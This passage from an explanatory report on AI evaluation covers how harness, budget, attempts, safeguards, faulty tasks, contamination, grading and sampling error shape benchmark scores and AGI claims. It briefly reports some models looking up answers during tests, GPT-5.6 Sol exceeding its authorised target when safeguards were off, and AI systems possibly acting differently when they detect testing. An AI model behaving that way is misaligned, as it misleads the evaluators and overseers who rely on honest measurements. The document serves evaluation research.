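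The argument for 99.9% is that it describes Astra as people would normally use it. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex retain that reasoning. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction for Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize later ran the Astra tests itself and found an even larger difference. The Provider Adapter is also closer to the conditions for the human players, who could remember their plans between moves.

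Its main weakness is that each company can supply different features, which Chollet called "a potential parity issue". He considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost.

The 99.9% figure is therefore better for judging Astra as a deployed system, and 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models. The choice would change the verdict at a threshold of 90%, which only the higher score passes, but it might not at a threshold set at the human average. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the semi-private games are about as hard for people, Astra scored above the average tester with either harness.

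ARC Prize now promises in its testing policy to report the two kinds of result separately and to label each one. However, its *Results* page lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness. In November 2026 the page showed 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, which repeats the unequal comparison. It also showed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Readers cannot tell from the page whether these systems matched Astra's better result under the same conditions.

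### The same effect in programming

The effect of the harness is not limited to puzzle games. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tested models on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public programming tasks in four languages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a plain harness called Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line, with Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool:

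| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The older GPT-5 gained the most, 25 points. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 did slightly better with Codex than the full version did with the plain harness. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that the smaller model was at least as good at programming.

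A developer's own set-up does not always give the higher score. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with Terminus-2, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. Other settings may also have differed, so the plain harness may not be the reason for the higher score.

CAIS also hid the project's saved history and blocked GitHub, a website where many programmers publish their code, because a model with an unrestricted command line could look up the correct repair in that history or download the repaired code. A high score could then partly reflect skill at finding the answer. CAIS warned that more capable models might find other ways around the test.

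### What a larger budget buys

A system's budget includes the computing power, time and money it can use for a task. More computing power often raises the score, but with diminishing returns. In December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 limit (quoted in Willison, 2024). With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%, an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling.

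More recent systems also gain little from extra reasoning effort when they already score near the top of a benchmark. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that raising the effort from high to max increased the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 88.3% to 90.4%, while its score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at 97.5%. ARC Prize had too little time before the release to run ARC-AGI-3 at max effort, so the model's official score of 30.16% may understate what it could do with the same harness.

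Astra's results with the Standard harness are less regular. Between low and max effort, its score rose from 17.5% to 62.7%, while the cost fell by about a third. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer steps, which saves more than the extra thinking costs. Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because it wrote more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept. But ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. Either way, a record of what the system actually used is more informative than the name of the effort level.

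Whether a system gets a score can depend on a spending limit. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 for one run on the semi-private games. All twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than that, so strictly applying the limit would have left Astra with no score.

The number of attempts is also part of the budget. If a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

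1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 78% of the time. The higher figure is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can often do this by running the code, but a patient who gets three different diagnoses usually can't.

Attempts matter even more when the system remembers earlier ones. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reported scores of 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from "warm runs", in which the system used what it had learned in previous runs. It also gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the knowledge that GPT-5.6 had gathered. Such scores measure what a system can do after practice or with another model's notes, not how quickly it learns an unfamiliar game, which is what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

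### Does a calculator make anyone more intelligent?

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. They point out that the human brain also consists of connected systems with different functions, so having separate parts is no reason to treat an AI system differently.

They also raise an objection to their own recommendation. If testers judge the whole system, the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on the harness around it. This is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

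The objection is strongest when a test is meant to measure a particular mental ability. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. A system that can search the internet might answer every question without remembering anything, so the test would measure its ability to search. The objection matters much less when testing whether a system can do a job. An accountant's employer cares whether the accounts are right and expects the accountant to use a calculator.

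Testers therefore have to decide which tools to allow for each ability. Burnell and colleagues ask that, at a minimum, the people who provide the human baseline get the same tools as the system. ARC Prize could not make that comparison when it tried Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. In the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

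It also matters who made the tool. Astra wrote its maze programs during the game, so they are evidence of its ability. The hand-built harness in the Duke test contained strategies people had worked out beforehand, so its success is partly evidence of their ability.

### Public, unrestricted and potential performance

Safeguards create another difference between systems that use the same model. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and can also add separate filters that block its answers. Either can make a capable system fail a test. It helps to distinguish three quantities:

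- **Public performance** is what the released version does with its safeguards on.
- **Unrestricted performance** is what the same model does, with the same tools, when the restrictions are lifted.
- **Potential performance** is what the model could do if someone later gave it better tools.

Suppose the town council's assistant, Clerk, as sold, completes 83 of its 100 tasks. It refuses another eight because they involve residents' personal records. It would complete six of these if its developer lifted the restriction, so its unrestricted performance is 89. If a new tool for reading old filing systems would raise the total to 96, its potential performance is at least 96. The threshold is 95, the median for the council's most experienced staff, so Clerk passes only on potential performance.

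A user choosing a product needs scores for the public version, measured with the settings and budget the user will have. Published scores don't always reflect what users can get. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher score came from a reasoning level that isn't commercially available for Sol.

A claim that a model is AGI should be tested on the model's performance without restrictions, because a model may refuse tasks it can do. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to measure this, because only the developer can remove restrictions from a closed system. If the claim is that a product on sale is AGI, the product should also meet the threshold as the public uses it. The test should use a general-purpose harness that exists when someone makes the claim, since tools that nobody has built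 cannot show that AGI has already arrived.

Safety decisions need an estimate of how well a model could perform, since safeguards can fail and better tools can appear after release. For example, Claude Opus 5 had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.16% in July, but it later cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to TNW. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% with the same model. Both results are weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests, and a harness might include help that would be useless in other games. Such results still matter for safety decisions, because an attacker can also build tools for one purpose.

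Nobody can measure potential performance directly, but testers can establish a minimum by giving skilled engineers a fixed time to improve the harness. They can then add a margin for further improvements others might make.

Safety testers who measure what a system tends to do also have to record which safeguards were on. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the released product's safeguards, and Astra did so in none. The 48% figure would therefore be a poor estimate of what an ordinary user of Sol would see.

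### What an assessor should record

An assessor can avoid most of these confusions by writing down the whole set-up before the test. This is how the council might complete the record for Clerk's test on 1 March:

| Item | What to record | Clerk's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact model and product version, date, and reasoning setting | Clerk 4.2, standard plan, 1 March, default reasoning |
| Harness | Name and version, instructions to the model, and who built it for what purpose | Vendor's office application, unmodified |
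| Tools | Everything the system can use, and any websites or files the tester has blocked | Web search and spreadsheet; answer files blocked |
| Memory | What the system keeps between steps, between tasks and from earlier tests | Full conversation within a task; saved memory on, but empty at the start |
| Budget | Limits on time, computing and money, and the amounts actually used | Ten minutes a task; $140 spent in total |
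| Attempts | Number allowed, and how the tester chooses the one that counts | One |
| Safeguards | Which are on, and how the tester scores refusals | All on; a refusal counts as a failure and also appears in a separate count |

The record should also identify which set of tasks was used. In July, The Decoder placed Sol's 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's came from the semi-private ones.

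Some entries will be incomplete, because a company may not disclose which model answers a request or what its filters do. The assessor should then write "unknown" and limit the verdict to the product as it behaved on that date. A threshold must specify the same entries. It is unclear whether Astra meets "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3", because that threshold omits them. Astra does not meet "at least 90% on the semi-private games, with the Standard harness, at max effort and in one run".

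## From a score to a conclusion about ability

A full record of the set-up shows which system earned a score, but not what the score means. Clerk completes 83 of the council's 100 tasks. To conclude from this that Clerk can do any desk job an ordinary adult can learn in a day, the personnel manager has to assume that the tasks are sound, that Clerk had not already seen the answers, that the marking was right, that the tasks represent desk jobs in general, and that the 200 adults set a fair standard. Researchers who checked well-known benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 found problems with most of these assumptions.

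### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming from 2024 until early 2026. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real fault reported in one of 12 open-source projects. The system gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. Automated tests that the system can't see then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken.

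OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

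About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, and there may be more among the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. If no honest attempt can pass those 82, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best systems had already reached 80.9%. A detector with a 90% threshold would therefore have flagged mainly systems that already had the answers.

OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark on which CAIS had compared harnesses. The next day a critic replied on the forum LessWrong with *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task asks for a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another task's tests come from a buggy version of the software, so a correct solution fails.

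OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks itself, as described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Human-supervised AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved only sound tasks could score at most 70%, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones.

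FrontierMath needed even more repair. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faulty tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | At least 82 | At least 16% |
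| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

Of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, 19 were faulty. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%.

The correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A stable ranking helps readers who want to know which model is best at mathematics, but a detector of AGI compares each score with a fixed threshold. An unchanged system could score below 90% on the old problems and above 90% on the corrected ones.

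### Answers the system has already seen

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned both the setting and the later software version that introduced it.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, another model rated how much it obtained, and people checked the worst cases. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Gemini could do so from a task's ID alone.

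Questioning of this kind can prove that a model has seen a task, but it can't rule out exposure, because the model may have learned from an answer without being able to recite it. It also doesn't show how many points the exposure added to the model's score.

Comparing scores on public and private tasks gives a rough estimate of how much training on the public tasks raised a model's score. SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 tasks from start-ups' private code, which models are very unlikely to have trained on. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, and GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%.

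Contamination may explain part of these drops, but the private tasks come from different software and could be harder. Human programmers could help separate the two explanations by attempting both sets. If their scores fell as far as the models' did, difficulty would be the likely cause. Another approach is to write new tasks that closely match the old ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites such a test for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on the new questions, probably because they had seen some of the old ones.

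The value of a private test set depends on keeping its problems secret. OpenAI helped to fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders have to rely on the company's word that it has not trained any model on those problems, though the arrangement does not show that it has.

A system can also look up the answer during the test, which CAIS had tried to prevent. Cursor, which makes programming tools and a competing model, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that in 63% of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's saved history or the web. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

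If the 63% applies to the higher score, the model had looked up answers worth about 55 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look them up. It could therefore probably have done most of those tasks without help. An invalid success is not evidence that the system lacks the ability, and only repeating the test without the shortcut can show whether the system has it.

### Work that passes the grader

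Automated tests may accept work that an expert would reject, even when the task is sound and the system did it unaided. In March 2026 METR published a study of this problem using SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, from three of the benchmark's projects and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

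The maintainers reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing who or what had written them. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgments vary.

METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of the human one. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's repairs, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI repairs that pass the automated tests. Some of the rejected repairs were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported fault.

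The choice of grader also changed the estimated time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes using automated grading and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks, but METR is confident that automated grading gives a much higher value.

Whether this gap matters depends on the ability being tested. If it is finding and fixing a fault, untidy code is no reason to fail a system. If it is doing a programmer's job, the maintainers are the better graders, but a fair test would also let the models respond to comments, as human programmers do, and these models had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

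METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the automated tests. When it checked this on 27 tasks, it found only one where a valid repair had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests that this is more common, at least on hard tasks. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

### Whether the tasks represent the ability

Even if every task is sound, private and correctly marked, the score measures only how well the system does these tasks. A claim about reasoning or general intelligence goes further. Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers support that step. They searched the proceedings of leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria.

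Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. About a third (32.4%) included a human baseline, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Still, nearly every paper had at least one weakness, so anyone who draws a broad conclusion from a score should have to justify it.

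Psychologists have two standard checks for construct validity: a test's results should agree with results from other tests of the same ability, and agree less with results from tests of different abilities. If Clerk's marks for scheduling rise and fall with its marks for reading long instructions, but not with its marks on another scheduling test, the council's scheduling test is probably measuring reading.

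Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a strict format, which can be hard for a model to produce. If Clerk works out an invoice correctly but puts the total in the wrong column, the council should know whether Clerk failed at arithmetic or at layout.

### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks borrow questions from human exams, but Mitchell questions whether a good mark means the same for a machine as for a person. One such exam, the American mathematics competition AIME, bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A teenager who does well could probably handle larger numbers, given time, but Bean and colleagues point out that language models have struggled with them.

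Another difference is that a small change in wording can alter a model's answer. Exams for people rarely ask the same question in several ways, because a person who understands one version usually understands the others.

Burnell and colleagues build their framework on the opposing view, that an ability consists of what a system can accomplish, and they deliberately ignore how it gets its results. For example, models receive text directly, without recognising letters on a page as people do. Burnell and colleagues accept this easier form of reading, and ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it. Human tests are also practical because most definitions of AGI compare a system with people, so testers need tests that people can take.

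The two positions are closer than they appear. If a machine gets the right results on every version of a task, there is little reason to deny that it has the ability, even if its methods are unfamiliar. The original exam can't show whether it would, because it leaves out variations that never trouble people. Testers can add these variations, such as larger numbers, new wording, irrelevant details and a different answer format. It is reasonable to conclude that a system has the broader ability if its score holds up through all of them. If the score collapses, the system has shown only that it is good at a particular kind of exam.

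### Measuring the people

An error in the human baseline shifts the threshold itself. The council's median of 80 comes from 200 adults, and another 200 would give a slightly different figure. If scores roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the median of *n* people is about

1.25 × *s* / √*n*

With a standard deviation of eight tasks, the 95% range for the true median runs from 78.6 to 81.4, so Clerk's score of 83 is above the range. If the council had tested only 20 adults, the range would run from 75.6 to 84.4, and the council couldn't have told whether 83 was above or below the human median. Higher thresholds require testing more people. If scores follow a bell curve, the same sample gives an estimate of the 99th percentile that is about three times as uncertain as its estimate of the median, because so few people score near the 99th percentile.

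A larger sample does not correct for recruiting the wrong people. If the council advertised only on a website for spreadsheet enthusiasts, 2,000 volunteers would give a precise figure for those enthusiasts, but not necessarily for the people the council meant to measure.

Pay also affects the result, because people who earn the same whatever they do may rush. Suppose 40 of the 200 adults click through the tasks and score below 70, while the rest try hard, all score higher, and have a true median of 80. The median of the whole group then falls to about 77.5. A version of Clerk with a long-run average of 78 would be above the threshold instead of below it, and repeating the test on more days would not correct the error. A bonus for good work, like the one METR paid its maintainers, reduces this risk. Testers should also decide how to identify careless participants before seeing the scores,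 since otherwise they could remove people until the threshold suited them.

An AI system's effort can vary too. It may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence than it seems that the system lacks an ability.

Models and people also have to be tested under the same conditions. In METR's study, the human programmers could usually revise their repairs after comments, but the models could not. The comparison therefore shows how far the models' first drafts fall short of finished human work. To measure how well people do in a single attempt, METR would have needed programmers to submit one repair without feedback.

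### Putting different tests on one scale

Few systems take all the same tests, and any one benchmark is useful only until systems saturate it. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, offers a way to compare test-takers who answered different questions. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty:

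P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

Suppose Clerk correctly answers 73% of a set of easy questions, each with a difficulty of 0. Another assistant, Ledger, correctly answers 50% of a harder set, each with a difficulty of 2. With *a* = 1 throughout, the formula gives Clerk an ability of 1 and Ledger an ability of 2, so Ledger is stronger despite its lower score. This comparison works only if other systems have answered both sets, because otherwise nobody can tell how much harder the second set is.

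The formula also shows at which levels of ability a test is informative. A very easy question reveals little about a strong system, which will almost certainly get it right. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, someone writing 1,000 questions can make them all about equally hard to measure a narrow range of ability precisely, or vary their difficulty widely to measure a wide range roughly. An AGI detector has one threshold, so most of its questions should have a difficulty close to that threshold.

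*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The paper fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and estimates a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, on a different scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

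An index value means little until someone converts it back into expected benchmark scores. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at about 142. The model scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. The index accounts for the difference by rating FrontierMath as harder.

A single score captures a good deal about current systems. The capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, even though they weren't fitted to those horizons. They are less reliable for detecting sudden changes. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They suggest treating such a result as a reason to investigate.

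### What a single index hides

Suppose ten equally difficult benchmarks each test one ability, and the index gives them equal weight. The best-fitting capability is then the one that predicts a system's average score. That average is 90% for both the system with full marks in nine abilities but no long-term memory and the system that scores 90% in all ten. With a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, both get a capability of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

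Comparing predicted scores with actual ones can reveal the missing ability. The index predicts that the forgetful system will score 90% on the memory benchmark, but it scores zero. Ho and colleagues compared scores in this way and found that Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse at recognising places from images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that two numbers explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was general capability. The second, which he called "Claudiness", was high for models that were good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

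This comparison also fails if every system lacks the ability. When all of them score zero on a memory test, the formula fits the data by giving the test a very high difficulty. The index then predicts the zeros, and the test looks like an ordinary hard benchmark instead of evidence of a shared weakness. If no benchmark tests memory, the index can't reflect the weakness.

A single scale of difficulty cannot represent both people and AI models. Almost anyone can remember a short shopping list until the next day. A test of that kind of memory would have to be easier than research mathematics for people and harder for AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human baselines to the data, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, and replaces the single capability with four. More dimensions help only if somebody has tested the abilities concerned,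 and someone must still decide how much of each one AGI requires.

Equal distances on a capability index may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares such an index with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. An index can still show that systems are improving at what benchmarks measure, but a claim that a system is "halfway to AGI" on such a scale has no clear meaning.

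## Sampling error and false alarms when many systems are tested every day

Even a sound test gives a score that depends partly on luck, because the tester could have drawn other tasks and the system might have handled the same tasks differently an hour later. This makes any single day's score imprecise. When many systems are tested every day for a year, some systems below the threshold will score above it by chance. The decision rule determines how many of these scores become false alarms.

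### The error in one day's score

Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 50%, and a system's true pass rate is exactly that. It would pass half of all the tasks that fit the definition. On a test of 50 items (single tasks or questions) drawn at random, it will often pass a few more or fewer than 25. The typical size of this error is the standard error, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing it beside every score. For a pass rate *p* on *n* items it is

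√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 50, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or between 36% and 64% here. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

Clerk's score of 83 out of 100 has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 90%. The council therefore can't conclude from one day's test that Clerk would pass more than 80% of a different set of office tasks.

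The formula understates the error in small tests. If a system passes all 50 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true pass rates and found that the usual 95% intervals for 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which extends from 93% to 100% when a system passes all 50 items. A perfect score on 50 items would therefore not show that a system is above a 95% threshold.

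Related items make the error larger still. If the 50 items are ten documents with five questions each, and a system that understands a document answers all five correctly, the test has only ten independent items. The standard error is then 15.8 points instead of 7.1. For a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

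### Why repeating the same items helps so little

Averaging a month of daily scores may reduce the sampling error, but how much depends on whether the test items change from day to day.

Two kinds of luck affect a score. Some items suit a system and others don't, so its average depends on which ones the tester drew. The system also passes an item on one run and fails it on the next. If the tester runs the same *n* items *K* times, the standard error of the average score is

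√((*B* + *R* / *K*) / *n*)

where *B* is the variance between items and *R* is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs shrink only the second part.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran AI programming agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which lets us estimate both parts of the variance. One agent averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The full standard error for 500 tasks at that pass rate is 2.2 points, so most of the variance must come from differences between tasks. The implied standard deviation of pass probability across tasks is 0.41. It is also 0.41 for a second agent, which averaged 31.4%.

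With a rounded value of 0.4, *B* is 0.16. At a pass rate of 50% the two variances add up to 0.25, which leaves 0.09 for *R*. These are the standard errors for 50 items a day:

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One day | 7.1 points |
| Thirty days, same 50 items | 5.7 points |
| Thirty days, 50 fresh items each day | 1.3 points |

A tester who treats thirty runs of the same items as 1,500 independent answers will report an error of 1.3 points when the true error is 5.7 points. The daily scores will look stable, but they may all be well above or below the system's true pass rate.

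Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero doesn't remove the variation between an agent's runs, though testers sometimes try this. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI web development, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues traced such changes to small differences early in a run. In one case, an agent's two runs matched for 93 tokens (pieces of text), but the agent then worded its next step differently, searched different places and got opposite results. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation because it can change the average score and turn variation between runs into variation between test items, which repeating the test can't reduce.

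The chance selection of test items matters much less when comparing two systems on the same items, because an easy set raises both scores and hardly changes the difference between them. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for a test of 164 programming problems. A gap between two separate scores must be about 11 points to be statistically significant, but 2 to 4 points is enough when the tester compares the systems item by item and averages several runs of each.

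This method helps less in detecting AGI because an AGI test compares a system with people. Luck in the choice of items cancels out only if the system and the people find the same items hard, and they often don't when the system's abilities are uneven.

### How far to believe one alarm

Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90% of the systems above the threshold (a sensitivity of 90%) and for 5% of those below it (a specificity of 95%). If 100 of 10,000 tested systems, or 1%, are above the threshold, the test raises 90 true alarms for those 100 and 495 false alarms for the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true.

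It is easier to see what drives this result with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

An alarm from this test multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, that gives 18 to 99, so about 15% of alarms are true. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would only increase the multiplier to 20. Raising the specificity to 99.9% instead would increase it to 900, and about 90% of alarms would then be true.

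Nobody knows the right starting probability that a new system is AGI, and it depends on the definition. Someone who starts at 50% should be 95% sure after the alarm, while a sceptic who starts at 0.1% should still be at less than 2%. Both can be reasoning correctly, so a single alarm from a test of this quality won't settle an argument like the one about Astra.

A second alarm would bring people with different starting estimates closer together. If it is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 18 again, and someone who started at 1% reaches 77%. But the second alarm is independent only if the second test uses new items. A system that passed because the items happened to suit it will probably pass the same items tomorrow.

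### A hundred systems for a year

Now suppose a laboratory tests 100 systems every day on 50 fresh items each. It uses the conventional 5% level, which means that a system exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of raising an alarm each day. For a threshold of 50%, the score has to be about 1.6 standard errors above it, or roughly 62%. If all 100 systems sit exactly at the threshold, the expected number of false alarms in a year is

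100 × 365 × 0.05 = 1,825

or five every day.

This is the worst case, because a weaker system needs more luck to reach the threshold. A system with a true pass rate of 40% has to score more than three standard errors above its average. A hundred such systems would raise about 33 false alarms a year, and a hundred systems at 30% would raise less than one. The number of false alarms depends mainly on how many systems are just below the threshold. A detector that raised no false alarms for years, while every product was far below the threshold, could start to raise them every week just when people would be most inclined to believe them, as a new generation approached the threshold.

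The simplest remedy is to require a higher score before raising an alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at or below 5%, the laboratory can divide 5% by the 36,500 tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each test then has a false-alarm chance of about one in 730,000, which corresponds to a score 4.7 standard errors above the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the test has 50 items, a system must pass at least 42 items, or 84%, to raise an alarm.

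Such a rule almost never gives a false alarm, but it also misses small crossings. If an update lifts a system from 50% to 60%, the system will pass 42 or more items on only about one day in 4,300, so detection will take 12 years on average. At the 5% level, it would take two or three days.

Testers who watch many systems use very strict rules. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercial access points to language models, about 4,500 checks a day. It reported a change only when a measurement was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. Such a strict rule works when changes are large compared with the noise, but it would miss a small rise in a pass rate, so an AGI detector has to combine evidence from several days.

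### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The 84% rule is wasteful because it judges each day alone. Thirty scores in a row near 60% are very strong evidence that a system is above 50%, but none of them would trigger it. The council's rule of three good days running uses a little more of the record, though it ignores how good the days were. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory quality control, keeps a running total of the evidence. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give it in this form:

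*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log(*f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ)))

Here *x*ₙ is the result on day *n*. The tester chooses two pass rates to tell apart, such as 50% and 60%. *f*₀(*x*ₙ) is the probability of the day's result if the true pass rate is 50%, *f*₁(*x*ₙ) is its probability if the rate is 60%, and log is the natural logarithm. A result that is more likely at 60% raises the total, and one that is more likely at 50% lowers it. The total starts at zero and never goes below it. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit *b*.

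With 50 items a day, of which the system passes *x*, the amount added is

*x* log(0.6/0.5) + (50 − *x*) log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.405*x* − 11.16

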